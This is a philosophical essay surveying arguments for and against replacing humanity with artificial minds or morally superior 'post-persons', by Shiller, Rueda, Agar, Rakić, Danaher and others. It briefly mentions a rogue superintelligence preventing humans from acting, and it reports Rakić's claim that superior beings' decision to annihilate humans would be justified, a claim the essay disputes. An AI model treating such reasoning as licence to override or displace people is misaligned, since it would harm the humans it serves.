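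He adds that almost any policy with large effects on the far future will do both good and harm. If the harms counted and the benefits did not, policies that do far more good than harm would be wrong. This is right, but it might show only that benefits to future people can offset harms to them. A benefit could have enough justifying weight to make a mixed policy permissible but lack the requiring weight that would give us reason to pursue the benefit when there is no harm to offset. The argument about raising and lowering well-being seems stronger to me, at least for choices in which some group or other is certain to exist.

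Procreative beneficence would support most of the same conclusions as the Future Beneficence Principle, but Shiller wants both because a decision to replace humanity would affect every later generation, while parents choose one child. If we could create a lasting utopia, its benefits would keep adding up, giving us a stronger reason to create it.

The thesis doesn't justify forcing replacement on people or call for anyone's suicide. Humans could have artificial successors instead of children, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. Because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, the process would also have to be fairly comfortable. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny. He deliberately leaves open whether his "should" expresses an obligation.

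### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller replies to three objections. One is that human imperfections make our lives better. Achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult, and a creature that got whatever it wanted might be happy but have a meaningless life. Shiller grants much of this, but replies that if obstacles are good for a creature, engineers could supply them, including a limited lifespan or a neurotic and mostly unsuccessful search for love. It is very unlikely that humans already have exactly the right amount of misery, and we don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later.

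This reply is convincing against the claim that our particular defects are ideal, but less convincing against the view that we have little idea which difficulties make a life better. An engineer who could include any imperfection might still include the wrong ones.

A more practical objection is that we could improve humans instead. Medicine might cure our diseases and delay death, and genetic changes might make us kinder. Shiller expects that building good lives from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed to be repaired. Our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment, and removing one defect may create a larger problem elsewhere. Even if we could perfect humans as quickly as we could create new beings, humans would still need a lot of food, land and space.

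Suppose that medicine raises the welfare of a human life from 50 to 80, the same as an artificial mind's. Someone who wants to create whichever being would live better then has no reason to prefer the mind, even though humans need more resources. The 100 units of resources in the replacement case would support 10 improved humans, with a total welfare of 800, or 100 minds, with a total of 8,000. The minds' only remaining advantage is their number, unless sustaining humans also does some other damage, as Shiller points out that it has done to the environment.

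The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that filling the planet with identical happy creatures would lose something of value. But he thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who share much the same physiology and goals. An artificial population might also leave more of the Earth to nature. He also doubts it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He adds that if preserving our species has value of its own, small communities of humans would be enough to secure it. This concession changes the proposal quite a lot, because humanity would then not go extinct. The outcome would look more like the compromise in which humans keep a tiny share of all resources.

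Shiller accepts that some readers will take his conclusion as evidence that one of his assumptions is false, and he suggests which ones they might reject. They could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. He considers this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge. But it doesn't answer the moral question, and a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. They could also claim that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. The obvious candidate is our naturalness, which artificial creatures lack by definition, but he thinks it ad hoc to make this a chief virtue. Or they could hold that we owe little to future generations, a view he calls extreme.

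A sceptic might also object without rejecting any of the three things that Shiller mentions. She can believe that we owe a great deal to whoever comes after us, and that we would be wrong to leave them a ruined planet, but deny that we have any reason to make sure that more of them exist.

### Posthumans and self-extinction

Successors might also descend from us. Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers what would happen if people kept making large heritable changes to their children's genes. After many generations, their descendants might have a very different genome and be unable to have children with ordinary humans, which would make them a new species.

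Rueda formulates a *Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity*, on which we have a moral duty to direct human enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than ours. He examines the principle and eventually rejects it. The main argument for it appeals to beneficence. If longer, healthier and more intelligent lives are better for those who live them, and posthumans would have such lives to a degree that we could not, concern for the welfare of future generations seems to favour posthumans. Savulescu has written that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

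Rueda applies procreative beneficence to humanity as a whole. He accepts that the principle binds only people who are going to have children. But almost everyone wants humanity to have descendants of some kind, so he takes this condition to be met. The remaining question is which descendants would have the best lives. The duty would be collective, like the duty to limit climate change, and no single couple could carry it out.

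Rueda thinks that, for someone strictly committed to impartial beneficence, the duty to create whichever beings would live better would include letting our own species die out. If a posthuman life contained twice the welfare of a human one, a posthuman future could be more valuable even with a smaller population. In the earlier figures, 10 humans with a welfare of 50 each have a total of 500, while 6 posthumans with 100 each have 600. Letting humanity end would then be morally required, rather than a noble sacrifice beyond our duty.

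Rueda considers the reply that posthumans don't exist yet and so have no preferences for us to satisfy. He grants that this works if morality is only about satisfying preferences. He therefore bases the principle on an older form of utilitarianism, described by R. M. Hare, in which the interests of possible happy people count and we should create those who would add most to total happiness. The argument starts from a rule for parents but ends up relying on something close to the total view.

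His own reasons for rejecting the duty are mostly about what would happen along the way:

- Large numbers of people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side. Unequal access to enhancement could create new hierarchies, and one group might dominate or attack the other.
- People who never become posthuman, and the animals that researchers experiment on, would bear heavy costs for the sake of beings who may never exist. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. The money could have gone to poverty or climate change instead.
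- Posthumans might not value what we value. A chimpanzee could not have planned a good life for a human, and we may be no better placed to plan one for posthumans.

Rueda considers answers to each. Humans would benefit somewhat from enhancement along the way, and the happiness of posthumans might be great and lasting enough to outweigh everyone's losses. We also already value health and intelligence, so we have some basis for predicting what would be good for our successors. He finds these answers too weak, and concludes that self-extinction is not a duty and that the whole programme is ethically flawed. He says that creating posthumans may seem good in principle but could go wrong in practice.

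These objections have less force against Shiller's proposal, since he assumes that replacement would be voluntary and impose little burden on existing people. If that happened, which it may be naive to expect, most of Rueda's complaints about the transition would no longer apply. His worry about values would partly remain, because an engineer could choose an artificial mind's desires more precisely than a genetic enhancer could choose a person's, but could still be mistaken about which desires make for a good life.

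### From selecting a successor to replacing humanity

Wanting descendants may not be enough to meet the condition in procreative beneficence, because most people want human descendants. A couple who have decided to have a human child haven't decided to have a child whether it is human or artificial. If they learned that an artificial child would live better, they might prefer to have neither, and the principle doesn't forbid that. Similarly, suppose humanity could create no successors, 10 humans, or 10 artificial minds who would live better. A rule that favours the best lives among those we create would count against creating the humans, and so perhaps against continuing our species, but it would give us no reason to create the minds rather than nobody.

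Suppose, though, that people really are determined to have successors of one kind or another. The replacement case still combines two changes, which come apart if we add an option in which the minds are no more numerous than the humans would have been:

| Option | Units used | Welfare of each being | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 humans | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 artificial minds | 10 | 80 | 800 |
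| 100 artificial minds | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |

Moving from 10 humans to 10 minds is like making the selection case's choice ten times, and it adds 300 points. Moving from 10 minds to 100 is an addition case, in which we put 90 idle units to use by creating 90 more beings, and it adds 7,200. So the selection rule accounts for 300 of the 7,500 points by which replacement is better, or 4%. Someone who accepts both the rule and the procreation asymmetry can agree about the 300 points and deny that the other 7,200 give us any reason to act.

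Perhaps we should extend the rule to populations and prefer the one whose members would live better. This favours the 100 minds, since each of them would be better off than any of the 10 humans. But it would also favour a single mind at 80 over ten billion humans at 79, which is very hard to believe. And it would give us no reason to prefer 100 minds to 10 equally well-off ones, so the efficient use of resources, which is part of the Artificial Replacement Thesis, would no longer matter.

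Shiller mentions two explanations of our duties to the future that correspond to these readings. We may have reason to produce as many people as possible at the highest levels of well-being, or reason to make the people who will exist as well off as possible. He doesn't choose between them. But we would satisfy the second reason if we created 10 minds and left 90 units idle, and it gives us no reason to create anyone at all.

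The missing premise is that an additional good life makes the world better and thereby gives us a reason to create it. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) draws on several works that defend something like this. Molly Gardner argues that beneficence towards the person who would be created can give us a reason to procreate. Stuart Rachels reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that it is good to add people whose lives would be worth living. Ben Bradley argues that the procreation asymmetry conflicts with the plausible principle that adding an irrelevant alternative should not affect how we compare the others. If any of them is right, the other 90 minds do matter.

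Shiller relies on another work that fits less well with this premise. To calm our fear of extinction, he cites James Lenman's argument that it is hard to see, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, why humanity should end later rather than sooner, especially if the number of humans doesn't matter. But if the number of humans doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the number of artificial minds should, and if it doesn't, most of the advantage of replacement disappears.

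Petersen, a philosopher at Roskilde, argues that the reasons Savulescu and Kahane give for favouring the child one will have could equally support choices that don't favour that child. If so, prospective parents might have to consider everyone their choice affects, not only their own child. That would still not establish the missing premise, because a person can care impartially about everyone who exists or will exist and see no reason to increase their number.

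Anyone who accepts the missing premise no longer needs procreative beneficence, because she can argue directly that 8,000 is more than 500. Accepting the premise can also mean giving up the preference for better lives that made the argument attractive. A parent choosing by procreative beneficence would take a human at 50 over any of the 100,000 tiny minds that the same 100 units could support. Someone who counts only the total would replace both the humans and the 100 flourishing minds with the tiny minds.

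*Eigenism* (2026) calls the pull of this reasoning the "temptation of replacement" and treats it as a version of the repugnant conclusion, with AIs as the larger, barely happy population. It proposes that individuals carry the most moral weight when they bring their community something irreplaceable, so even huge numbers of interchangeable minds would not justify replacing humans. This might protect humans from being outweighed by greater numbers. But each of a million copies can still have its own pain, and if we give that pain less weight because the community could easily do without the mind that feels it, we no longer seem to value that mind for its own sake.

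## The dispute over creating beings with a higher moral status than persons

The arguments so far favour successors because they would live better than humans or be more numerous. Some philosophers think successors might also be super-patients, with a higher moral status than ours. They disagree about whether we would then have a duty to create such beings or a duty not to.

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug. Without it, a human patient will lose 30 points of welfare and a successor will lose 20. If the two have equal status, the human should get the dose. If the successor's interests count double, its loss counts as 40, so the successor should get the dose even though it has less to lose. This difference in status doesn't depend on how good either patient's life is. A being could have a higher status without having an especially good life, and a super-beneficiary need not have a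 higher status.

Moral status also affects whom we may kill. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, supposes we agree that we may kill one innocent person only if this is the sole way to stop about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suggests that it might be permissible to kill one of us to save only 900 supra-persons, while killing one of them might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 of us. But McMahan also gives supra-persons longer lives and a greater capacity for well-being, so his numbers may partly reflect how much more a supra-person would lose by dying.

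### Whether any status is higher than a person's

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible. Agar sets out Buchanan's reasons in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* before disputing them. Buchanan follows Kant in taking a person to be a being capable of practical reasoning, who can answer to others for what she does and expect the same of them. He treats personhood as a threshold, so all that matters is whether a being has this capacity. On a scalar account, by contrast, status would rise with every improvement in the capacity. Some people reason much better than others, yet we don't think they have a stronger right to life. If we improved someone's reasoning further, Buchanan would expect the result to be an enhanced person, not a being with a higher moral status.

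Agar replies that there are two kinds of threshold. Above a *strong threshold*, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a *weak threshold*, moderate improvements do not change it, but a large enough one could. For example, a language school might put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who learns enough will move up to the advanced class. The equality we recognise among human persons is consistent with either kind of threshold, because the whole human range may be narrow compared with what is possible.

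Buchanan also complains that nobody has described what a higher threshold would be like. McMahan suggests two capacities that supra-persons might have. The first is a strong form of free will. People may have been right to think it would set us above animals, but wrong to think we have it. The second is the ability to experience someone else's state of mind directly while reflecting on it from one's own point of view, which could serve moral agency better than empathy does.

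Agar thinks we should expect to find it difficult to describe a moral status higher than that of persons. If a status depends on the ability to reason in a certain way, anyone who fully understood that way of reasoning could already do it, just as anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. He proposes that we ask what minds better than ours would probably conclude and defer to them, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

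Agar gives an inductive argument that there is a moral status higher than that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, so it would be surprising if there were no status above ours. Agar calls beings with such a status *post-persons* and calls us *mere persons*. A posthuman need not be a post-person, since a being could be too different to count as human and still be our moral equal.

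Three cases are weak evidence, and these three don't clearly support the conclusion. The step from rocks to sheep brought sentience, and the step from sheep to persons brought practical reasoning. These steps suggest that gaining a new capacity can raise a being's status, which Buchanan could accept, but they don't suggest that having more of an existing capacity can. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that simply increasing the capacities we have wouldn't raise our status, so he relies on the possibility that new ones would emerge.

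A successor might also have a stronger claim than one person without having a higher status. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel imagines an artificial mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge. Even if every person counts equally, there may be no definite answer to whether it counts as one person or a hundred.

### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar argues that, if post-persons are possible, it would be wrong to risk creating these beings with a higher moral status than ours. He assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserve. His objection is that we would be entitled to less once they existed.

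He distinguishes two situations in which someone might gain from our deaths. In a *supreme emergency*, killing a few people would prevent a great many deaths, and most of us think it could be permissible. In a *supreme opportunity*, killing a few people would bring others a great benefit, such as a medical breakthrough, and we think it is not permissible. Our capacity for practical reasoning might protect us in the second situation, and we would keep that capacity if post-persons arrived. Or we might be protected because nobody involved has a higher status than we do, in which case the arrival of post-persons would remove the protection.

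Agar prefers the second explanation because beings of lower status don't have this protection now. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we run painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might be justified in experimenting on us in the same way. They would probably owe us little in return, since we would not put a monkey ahead of a human on a waiting list for Parkinson's treatment just because monkeys had suffered in the research.

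These examples fit the first explanation equally well. If practical reasoning is what protects us, monkeys lack the protection because they can't reason practically, and they would lack it even if humans didn't exist. So even someone who approves of the experiments has no reason yet to think that post-persons could permissibly experiment on her.

Agar describes post-persons as especially needy beings, whose needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. He holds that we have no obligation to create them, and that we can avoid creating their needs by not creating them. In effect, he assumes that our reasons to benefit post-persons are conditional on their existence. He doesn't argue for this premise, but it makes the choice easy if he is right about the risk. The lack of an obligation would show only that we may refrain from creating post-persons. But if creating them also poses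 a serious risk to mere persons, and no reason in favor is strong enough to outweigh it, creating them looks wrong.

### Whether benefits to post-persons could outweigh the harm

In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, Persson (2013) objects that something can be bad for mere persons without being bad overall, so Agar would also have to show that the benefits to post-persons don't morally outweigh the burdens on us. Replying to another of Persson's criticisms in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, Agar (2013) says that even significant benefits to radically enhanced people would not make up for victimising the unenhanced, who would be the worst off. With this second premise about value, he can allow that the good of post-persons counts, so long as the worst off have a strong enough priority.

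Agar was answering the criticism that a harm gives us a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing only if they would act wrongly in causing it (*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*). Morally enhanced people would be unlikely to act wrongly. But this condition seems too strict. Agar imagines a world in which climate change has made food scarce and officials share out what remains as fairly as possible. Someone who goes hungry can't complain about how the officials shared the food, but she can complain about the earlier choices that made it scarce. Similarly, the human patient in the hospital would have got the drug if nobody had created the successor, so she has lost something even if the hospital was right to give the successor the dose.

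In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) calls this loss a "meta-harm", the harm of becoming more liable to permissible harm. Douglas, who devised the distinction between strong and weak thresholds, agrees that post-persons may be possible. But he doubts that the fate of monkeys shows how we would fare among post-persons, because humans often mistreat monkeys, while the post-persons in the argument never mistreat anyone. It would be fairer to compare us with animals in a world where humans did to them only what morality allows, and morality might require humans to compensate those animals.

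Douglas's more important point is that creating post-persons could be justified even if mere persons were worse off overall. He imagines a world with all the animals that now exist but no persons, and a God-like observer deciding whether to add persons. The animals would be worse off, partly because persons could permissibly sacrifice them, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not at all clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. Douglas thinks we might likewise be justified in creating post-persons, and that the case might be stronger still if existing people could become post-persons while remaining the same individuals, since they would gain too.

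This is a good reply to the claim that harm to us is enough to decide the question. But the observer's reason to create persons is that their lives would go well, and their higher status counts only as a disadvantage for the animals. Douglas also needs the premise that we have reason to add good lives to the world, and anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry will deny that this reason could oblige us to do so. Even with that premise, he concludes only that creating post-persons may be permissible, not that refraining would be wrong.

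We might also have a reason to create post-persons for our own sake. Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous* quotes Persson's suggestion that morally wiser post-persons could help mere persons avoid catastrophe. If the catastrophe were likely enough, this might even be a requiring reason, but it would depend on their wisdom rather than their higher status, so equally wise beings of our own status would do as well.

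### Rakić's argument for a duty

Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, argues that creating post-persons is a duty, provided that they are morally better than us. He thinks Agar is wrong to define them only by what they can understand, because humans often know what they ought to do and fail to do it. A tired man who takes the last seat on a bus before a pregnant woman can reach it may know that he shouldn't. For Rakić, *moral enhancement* can include a better understanding of morality, but it is mainly a stronger inclination to act on what one believes is right. On his account, animals can't reason morally, mere persons can but don't always act accordingly, and post-persons always would.

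This makes post-persons much easier to imagine. It is less clear that they would have a higher moral status than persons. Someone who always keeps her promises is more admirable than someone who sometimes breaks them, but we don't think a hospital should treat her first.

Rakić then offers an inductive argument that we would be fairly safe. Many people have moral qualms about wiping out species of lower status, and their qualms are stronger for chimpanzees or dogs than for cockroaches. Morally better beings would probably have stronger qualms about wiping us out. They might also feel a special duty to the people who chose to create them, which is one reason he insists that moral enhancement be voluntary. He admits that they might still sacrifice some of us in a supreme emergency or a supreme opportunity. If the argument succeeds, it removes much of the case against creating post-persons,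 but it doesn't give us a reason to create them.

To get from "justified" to "must", he relies on a deduction:

1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgments than mere persons.
2. Post-persons are morally enhanced.
3. So post-persons make better moral judgments than mere persons.

Rakić infers that if post-persons decided to annihilate us, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive. He adds that we are obliged to improve our moral judgments, and concludes that we have a duty to create post-persons.

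The first premise depends on the part of his definition about understanding. A being that differed from us only in always acting on its moral beliefs would judge no better than we do, and it would be more dangerous if those beliefs were mistaken. Even a being that usually judges better than we do can be wrong on a given occasion, so its decision to annihilate us would not necessarily be right.

The larger difficulty is that a duty to improve our judgments doesn't require us to create beings who judge better. A woman who ought to improve her Spanish doesn't do so by raising a child who speaks it fluently. We could satisfy the duty by becoming post-persons ourselves, which Rakić allows, but that would be self-improvement. To derive a duty to create new beings, he needs a different premise, that a world with better moral judgment and conduct is a better world and that we must bring it about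 even at the risk of our own extinction. This resembles the total view with virtue in place of welfare. Deference to post-persons doesn't support the premise either, because they might agree with Agar that we shouldn't create them.

### Higher status without a better life

Suppose we could create either of two beings. Each would have a welfare of 80, and they would be equally virtuous and equally useful to others, but one would have a further capacity that gives it twice the other's moral status. Would its higher status itself give us more reason to create it?

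If valuing a being as an end means having reasons to treat it well, then valuing beings with a higher moral status than persons does not oblige us to create them. Their higher status would give them stronger claims once they existed, but that is no reason to create them, just as a senior creditor's right to be paid before others is no reason to borrow from him. Their stronger claims may even be a reason to create beings of lower status instead.

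A total theorist could answer differently by multiplying each being's welfare by its status. The higher-status being would then add 160 to the value of the world, and the other 80. This assumes both that we have reason to add good lives and that a being's status affects how much value its life adds. An ordinary utilitarian accepts only the first assumption, since she gives a point of welfare the same weight whoever enjoys it.

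For someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry, doubling the weight of a possible being's happiness because of its higher status still gives us no requiring reason to create it. Doubling the weight of its misery does strengthen the reason against creating it, because a life at −20 would now count as −40.

Agar therefore has the stronger argument on this point, though his prohibition depends on his doubtful account of what protects us from being sacrificed. Neither Douglas nor Rakić gives a reason to create post-persons that comes from their higher moral status. Douglas relies on the value of good lives and Rakić on the value of moral excellence, and a being could have either without having a higher status than a person.

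The selection case, in which we choose which of two beings to create, doesn't help either. McMahan finds it intuitive that we have a strong reason to choose the better life in such a case even if we have no significant reason to create anyone, though he is unsure whether these views are coherent together. But the two beings here would live equally well, so that reason doesn't favour either. If the higher-status being would also be entitled to the last dose of a drug that a human needs more, we have some reason to create the other being.

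## Successors as heirs who carry on what humanity values

We leave a lot unfinished when we die, and many of us want someone to continue it, whether or not that would increase total welfare. If a posthuman or an artificial mind could do this, we may have a reason to create it that doesn't depend on its moral status or on how good its own life would be. Philosophers developed most reasons of this kind with human descendants in mind, and it isn't obvious that they extend to other successors.

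### Why it matters that others live after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine living to a normal old age but always knowing that a catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. The catastrophe won't hurt you, yet Scheffler thinks most of us would be devastated and many of our projects would lose their point. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives the example of someone who finds a cure for cancer. Her work loses some of its meaning if nobody will be left to need it.

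This reaction might only show that we don't want our children and friends to die in a catastrophe. So Scheffler also imagines that everyone alive is infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one else is born, as in the novel *The Children of Men*. He thinks we would still despair, although the people who would never be born are strangers to us. He concludes that much of what we value depends on a *collective afterlife*, meaning other people living on after us. It also seems to matter that they really will exist. If a pill could make us falsely believe that humanity would continue, few of us would expect it to protect the value of our lives.

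Danaher admits that the argument won't move anyone who doesn't share these reactions. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that the argument turns life into a Ponzi scheme, since each generation needs a later one to give its life meaning and the series has to stop somewhere. Danaher thinks it unlikely that the troubles of some very distant generation could take away the value of our lives now. This seems right, because a cure that helps people for ten thousand years was worth finding even if humanity then comes to an end. But it suggests that we need only some later generations, not an endless series.

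### The survival of humanity

Humanity's survival may matter for its own sake, not only for what it does for us. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts two explanations of why extinction would be so terrible. Some people, such as Bostrom, point to the number of flourishing lives that would be lost. Others think it is important to conserve valuable things that already exist, and they count humanity among them.

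Johann Frick takes the conserving view in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017). He thinks humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a wonder of nature may be, and that the right response is to sustain it into the future. He can therefore deny that we have reason to create happy people for the sake of their happiness and still hold that we should not let humanity die out. Similarly, a two-hundred-year-old orchestra must recruit new violinists to survive. If the orchestra is worth preserving, that is a reason to recruit them, but not a reason to have as many as possible.

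It is harder to say what would count as humanity's survival. *‘Humanity’* discusses a case of Frick's in which human generations follow one another without ever learning that earlier ones existed, so each starts from scratch. Frick says that the species survives but that a lot of what we mean by "humanity" does not. So biological descent isn't enough for humanity to survive, but the case doesn't show that it is unnecessary. An artificial people who knew our history and added to it might continue humanity better than humans who knew nothing of it. Or they might only preserve a record of humanity without continuing it.

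Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), went further than Frick and argued that our first duty to the future is to ensure that humanity exists. He thought we owe this to the idea of humanity rather than to the individuals who would be born. Humans can take responsibility, and Jonas thought we must keep that capacity in the world. An artificial mind that could take responsibility might seem to qualify as an heir on this ground, though Jonas also wanted to protect human nature from technological redesign, which makes his argument hard to use in support of building one.

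Kaczmarek and Beard offer another argument in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019). They argue that even if everyone freely agreed to let humanity die out, this would wrong our forebears, who made great sacrifices for the good of posterity. As they later put it, someone who makes a sacrifice for your good entrusts you with a duty to get as much value as possible from it. If your great-grandmother went hungry to plant an orchard for her descendants, you would wrong her by letting it rot.

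Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is ambiguous what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence with a good life is a benefit. If it isn't, we could eat all the fruit ourselves, have no children and still make good use of the orchard. If it is, the argument depends on a claim about the value of new lives close to the one the total view needs. It is also unclear whether successors would fulfil what we owe, since a woman who planted trees for her great-grandchildren might feel cheated if the fruit went to robots.

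The philosopher Handfield argues that our main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which will arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons will probably favour extinction. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) objects that views which add further values to the welfare of future lives face conflicts they can't plausibly resolve, and therefore prefers to rely on welfare alone. Suppose humanity could survive only in misery. Humanity's final value would favour survival, but the welfare of future people would count against it. Frick could say that enough misery outweighs the final value, but then he would have to say how much is enough.

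### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher extends Scheffler's argument to *artificial offspring*, beings we build who are like us in how they perceive the world and in much of what they care about, but less fragile. His model is Lal, the child whom the android Data builds for himself in an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Artificial offspring need not resemble children or depend on parents. They should also not be drastically more intelligent than we are, because they might then stop caring about our projects. His argument runs roughly as follows:

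1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to favour projects that are more likely to sustain whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to favour projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind.
5. So we have reason to try to create artificial offspring.

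Danaher replaces the human beings in Scheffler's argument with human-like ones. He points out that, in the infertility case, we mourn the absence of strangers, so a family tie can't be what matters. He thinks it more plausible that we want people to go on living lives like ours, with similar values and aspirations, than that we want them to belong to our species. But the people missing in the infertility case would all have been human, so the case can't show which of these we want.

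Danaher therefore imagines the same catastrophe with artificial offspring. The next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus destroys them all thirty days after you die. He reports a similar despair. This case has the same weakness as Scheffler's original, since our despair may simply come from not wanting such beings to die. A better test would be to suppose that everyone is infertile but engineers can build artificial heirs, and ask whether our despair would lift. It might lift for a mathematician who wants someone to prove her conjecture. It would probably lift much less for a poet who writes about growing old. The cancer researcher might get no comfort, because Danaher's heirs would be well protected from disease and have no use for her cure.

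Danaher gives several reasons for thinking artificial offspring better than children. They could pursue science, art and moral improvement without tiring, and be less prone to weakness of will. They would also have a better chance of leaving Earth before the sun destroys it, because they would need no oxygen or water and could survive a very long voyage. He thinks we should hedge against the possibility that permanence matters, though he doesn't claim that our lives are meaningless unless something of ours lasts forever. Building heirs would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy, and the heirs themselves might detect damage without feeling pain.

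Some of his replies to objections are better than others:

- We might enhance our biological children instead. Like Shiller, Danaher would rather start afresh than repair an evolved body, and he adds that a child who had overcome all these frailties would itself be an artificial being.
- Scheffler thinks that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable. Danaher answers that artificial offspring would still face accidents, violence and the loss of their power supply.
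- Artificial offspring might not be sentient. Danaher answers that we can only infer sentience from behaviour, even in other humans. But other humans also have brains like ours. Engineers could build a machine to act as we do, and it might then do so whether or not it felt anything.
- The money might do more good elsewhere, and very intelligent machines might be dangerous. Danaher answers that we already waste money on worse things, and that we can proceed carefully while continuing to have children.

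The last reply matters because it makes artificial offspring a second way to carry on our projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans have a 90% chance of lasting long enough to carry them on, and that artificial heirs would have an independent 50% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 95%, since both fail only 5% of the time. If building the heirs also endangered humans and cut our own chance to 80%, the combined chance would be 90%, the same as without the heirs. Someone satisfied with any heirs should therefore accept almost ten points of extra risk to humanity, while someone who wants human heirs should accept none. How much risk is acceptable thus depends on whether Danaher was right to replace "human" with "human-like".

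Despite his title, Danaher doesn't claim that we have an obligation to create successors. He calls the reason in his second premise prudential and says that competing moral obligations could outweigh it. Although he thinks that what happens to later generations matters, his argument concerns only how their existence affects us. A person who ignores this reason may miss a chance of a more meaningful life, but that alone doesn't mean she wrongs anyone.

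### Successors as insurance against extinction

A more cautious proposal is to create artificial successors only if humans can't survive. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine that climate change or a series of incurable viruses slowly makes the Earth uninhabitable, and that we build humanoid robots to take over from us before the last people die.

Some of these robots would replace particular individuals. Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot, Klara, impersonate her daughter if the girl dies. A robot could observe a person to learn her voice, knowledge, tastes and affections, and it could store her memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Other robots would have an average human psychology with some selected traits. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that people would agree in time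 on which traits to pass on, so they suggest that we vote to let a machine-learning algorithm choose.

Their main premise is that humans collectively have intrinsic value, so our disappearance would be a loss to the universe. They argue that if extinction destroys something of value, we should try to rescue at least part of it. They support the premise with Guy Kahane's view that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the value of the domain it belongs to. On this view, if Earth is the only place with sentient life, that life matters on a cosmic scale, and humans probably matter most.

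The appeal to the cosmos is weaker than it seems. Suppose everything valuable about humanity comes to 100. If the universe contains nothing else of value, our extinction removes all the value there is. If alien civilisations contribute another million, it removes about 0.01%. But 100 is lost in both cases, and that is what a rescue could save. The important question is how much of the 100 would pass to the robots.

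Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly. The effort of creating successors might do more good if we put it into preventing the disaster. Erler also doubts that successors would insure us against a disaster caused by AI, because a rogue superintelligence could stop us from building them. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. Erler replies that if we had AI systems friendly and powerful enough to do that, we should expect them to be able to save humanity as well.

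Erler grants that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that we can work on prevention and prepare successors at the same time, as someone can install a smoke alarm and also insure the house. This is reasonable as long as preparing successors doesn't take much from prevention. The point about rogue AI is more serious, since the successors may fail in one of the disasters for which people might most want them.

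### Heirs without consciousness

Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are. They accept that much of the value in human life would then disappear, but they think some would remain, because the robots could keep and extend our knowledge and could act well towards one another. In the novel, Klara gives up a component she needs in the hope of saving the girl. The robots might also restart life from simple chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until beings like us existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that such robots would have a new kind of value, more than instrumental but less than fully intrinsic.

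Walter Glannon, in a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's article, asks whether creating successor beings could give rise to value. In their response, Lavazza and Vilaça describe robot successors as witnesses to what humans did and as builders of future intrinsic value. They also cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 responded much like randomly sampled people on a personality test and in games that measure traits such as trust and fairness. This is some evidence that a machine could behave like a human heir, but it doesn't show that anything would matter to the machine.

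Erler's objection is harder to answer. He allows that an unconscious robot might be the same person as the human it replaced, if personal identity consists in connections between mental states and those states don't require experience. But he thinks few of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. A world of machines that kept advancing science and culture with no conscious observer seems to have the same defect. He concludes that we would have much stronger reasons to create successors if they were conscious.

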